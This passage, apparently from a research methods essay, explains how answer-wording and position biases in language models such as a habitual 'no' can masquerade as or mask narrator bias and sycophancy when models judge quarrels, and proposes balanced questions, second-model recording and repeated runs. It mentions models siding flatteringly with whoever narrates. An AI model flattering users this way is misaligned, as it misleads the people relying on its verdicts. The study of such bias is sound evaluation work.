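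Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking tended to answer no whether the question was about approval or opposition, scoring −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always no) to +1 (always yes). It would have looked highly disapproving if asked only about approval and permissive if asked only about opposition.

Huang then separated the possible causes. Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt showed that −0.70 of the score came from the word and −0.21 from its position, because the model tended to choose the option listed last. Huang also replaced the words with the letters A and B, varying which letter meant yes and which came first, to test whether the model tended to reject proposals whatever the label. It showed no clear tendency either way (+0.04), so almost none of the apparent moral shift reflected a change in moral judgement.

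The same habit could be mistaken for narrator bias. Suppose a model answers "no" to every question, regardless of how it judges the quarrel. If Paul and Marta each ask, "Was I wrong?", it clears them both and looks sycophantic. If each asks, "Was I right?", it rejects them both and looks biased against narrators.

Balancing the wording helps, but one pair of opposites may not be enough. GPT-5.6 Luna with no reasoning seemed unbiased on the approve-and-oppose comparison, scoring only −0.08, but it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when letters replaced the words. This preference also depended partly on the wording. When Huang rewrote the whole question in a supplement instead of changing one verb, the preference shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero.

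These biases were largest where a model was almost evenly divided and nearly vanished where its view was firm. So the close quarrels that are best for detecting narrator bias are also the most prone to this error. Huang's dilemmas concern what someone should do, with no user involved, so the size of the effect in quarrels is unknown.

The combined test should ask the same questions about every version, whoever narrates it. "Was Paul in the wrong?" should alternate with "Was Paul in the right?", Paul's name should come first half the time, and the blame scale should sometimes run from 10 down to 0. A bias towards "no" would then mostly cancel out when the researcher subtracts the results for one version from those for the other. Isley and colleagues changed the closing question along with the narrator, ending their third-person rewrites with "Did Person A act wrongly?" but keeping the forum's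 own question in the originals.

Another remedy is to have the model give its decision in its own words and have a second model record it. When Huang did this, 97.5% of the replies contained a clear decision, and two recording models from different developers recorded the same decision for 99.3% of the replies that both scored. These results are far better than the classifier's on the open-ended advice that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected, probably because Huang's prompts told the models to decide. For Paul and Marta, the prompt could ask the model to state plainly whether each was in the wrong.

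### Other checks

- **Unchanged facts.** Readers who don't know the purpose of the test should answer the same factual questions about each version, such as whether Marta asked Paul to keep her secret. The researcher should repair or drop any dispute where the answers differ. Wang's audit shows why the researcher can't leave this to the software that writes them.
- **Repeated runs.** The researcher should run every prompt several times and report how often the verdict changes when nothing else does. Sharma and colleagues collected five verdicts on each version of 150 posts, and individual verdicts matched the majority 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Repetition can't replace rewording, however. In Huang's rating questions, random variation between runs typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between equivalent wordings. Asking one biased question a thousand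 times mostly measures its bias more precisely.
- **Abstentions.** These need a separate count for each narrator. The format affects them too. When the models had to explain first and then choose a label, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found no verdict in only 0.2% of answers on unedited posts, far fewer than in the free replies. Every disagreement between Huang's two recording models was about whether a reply had reached a decision at all.
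- **Independent authors.** No model should judge texts that it wrote, as GPT-4o did for Cheng and colleagues, because it may respond to its own style. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash for their edits and kept it out of the judging. Human writers would be safer still, since models from one developer may share a style.
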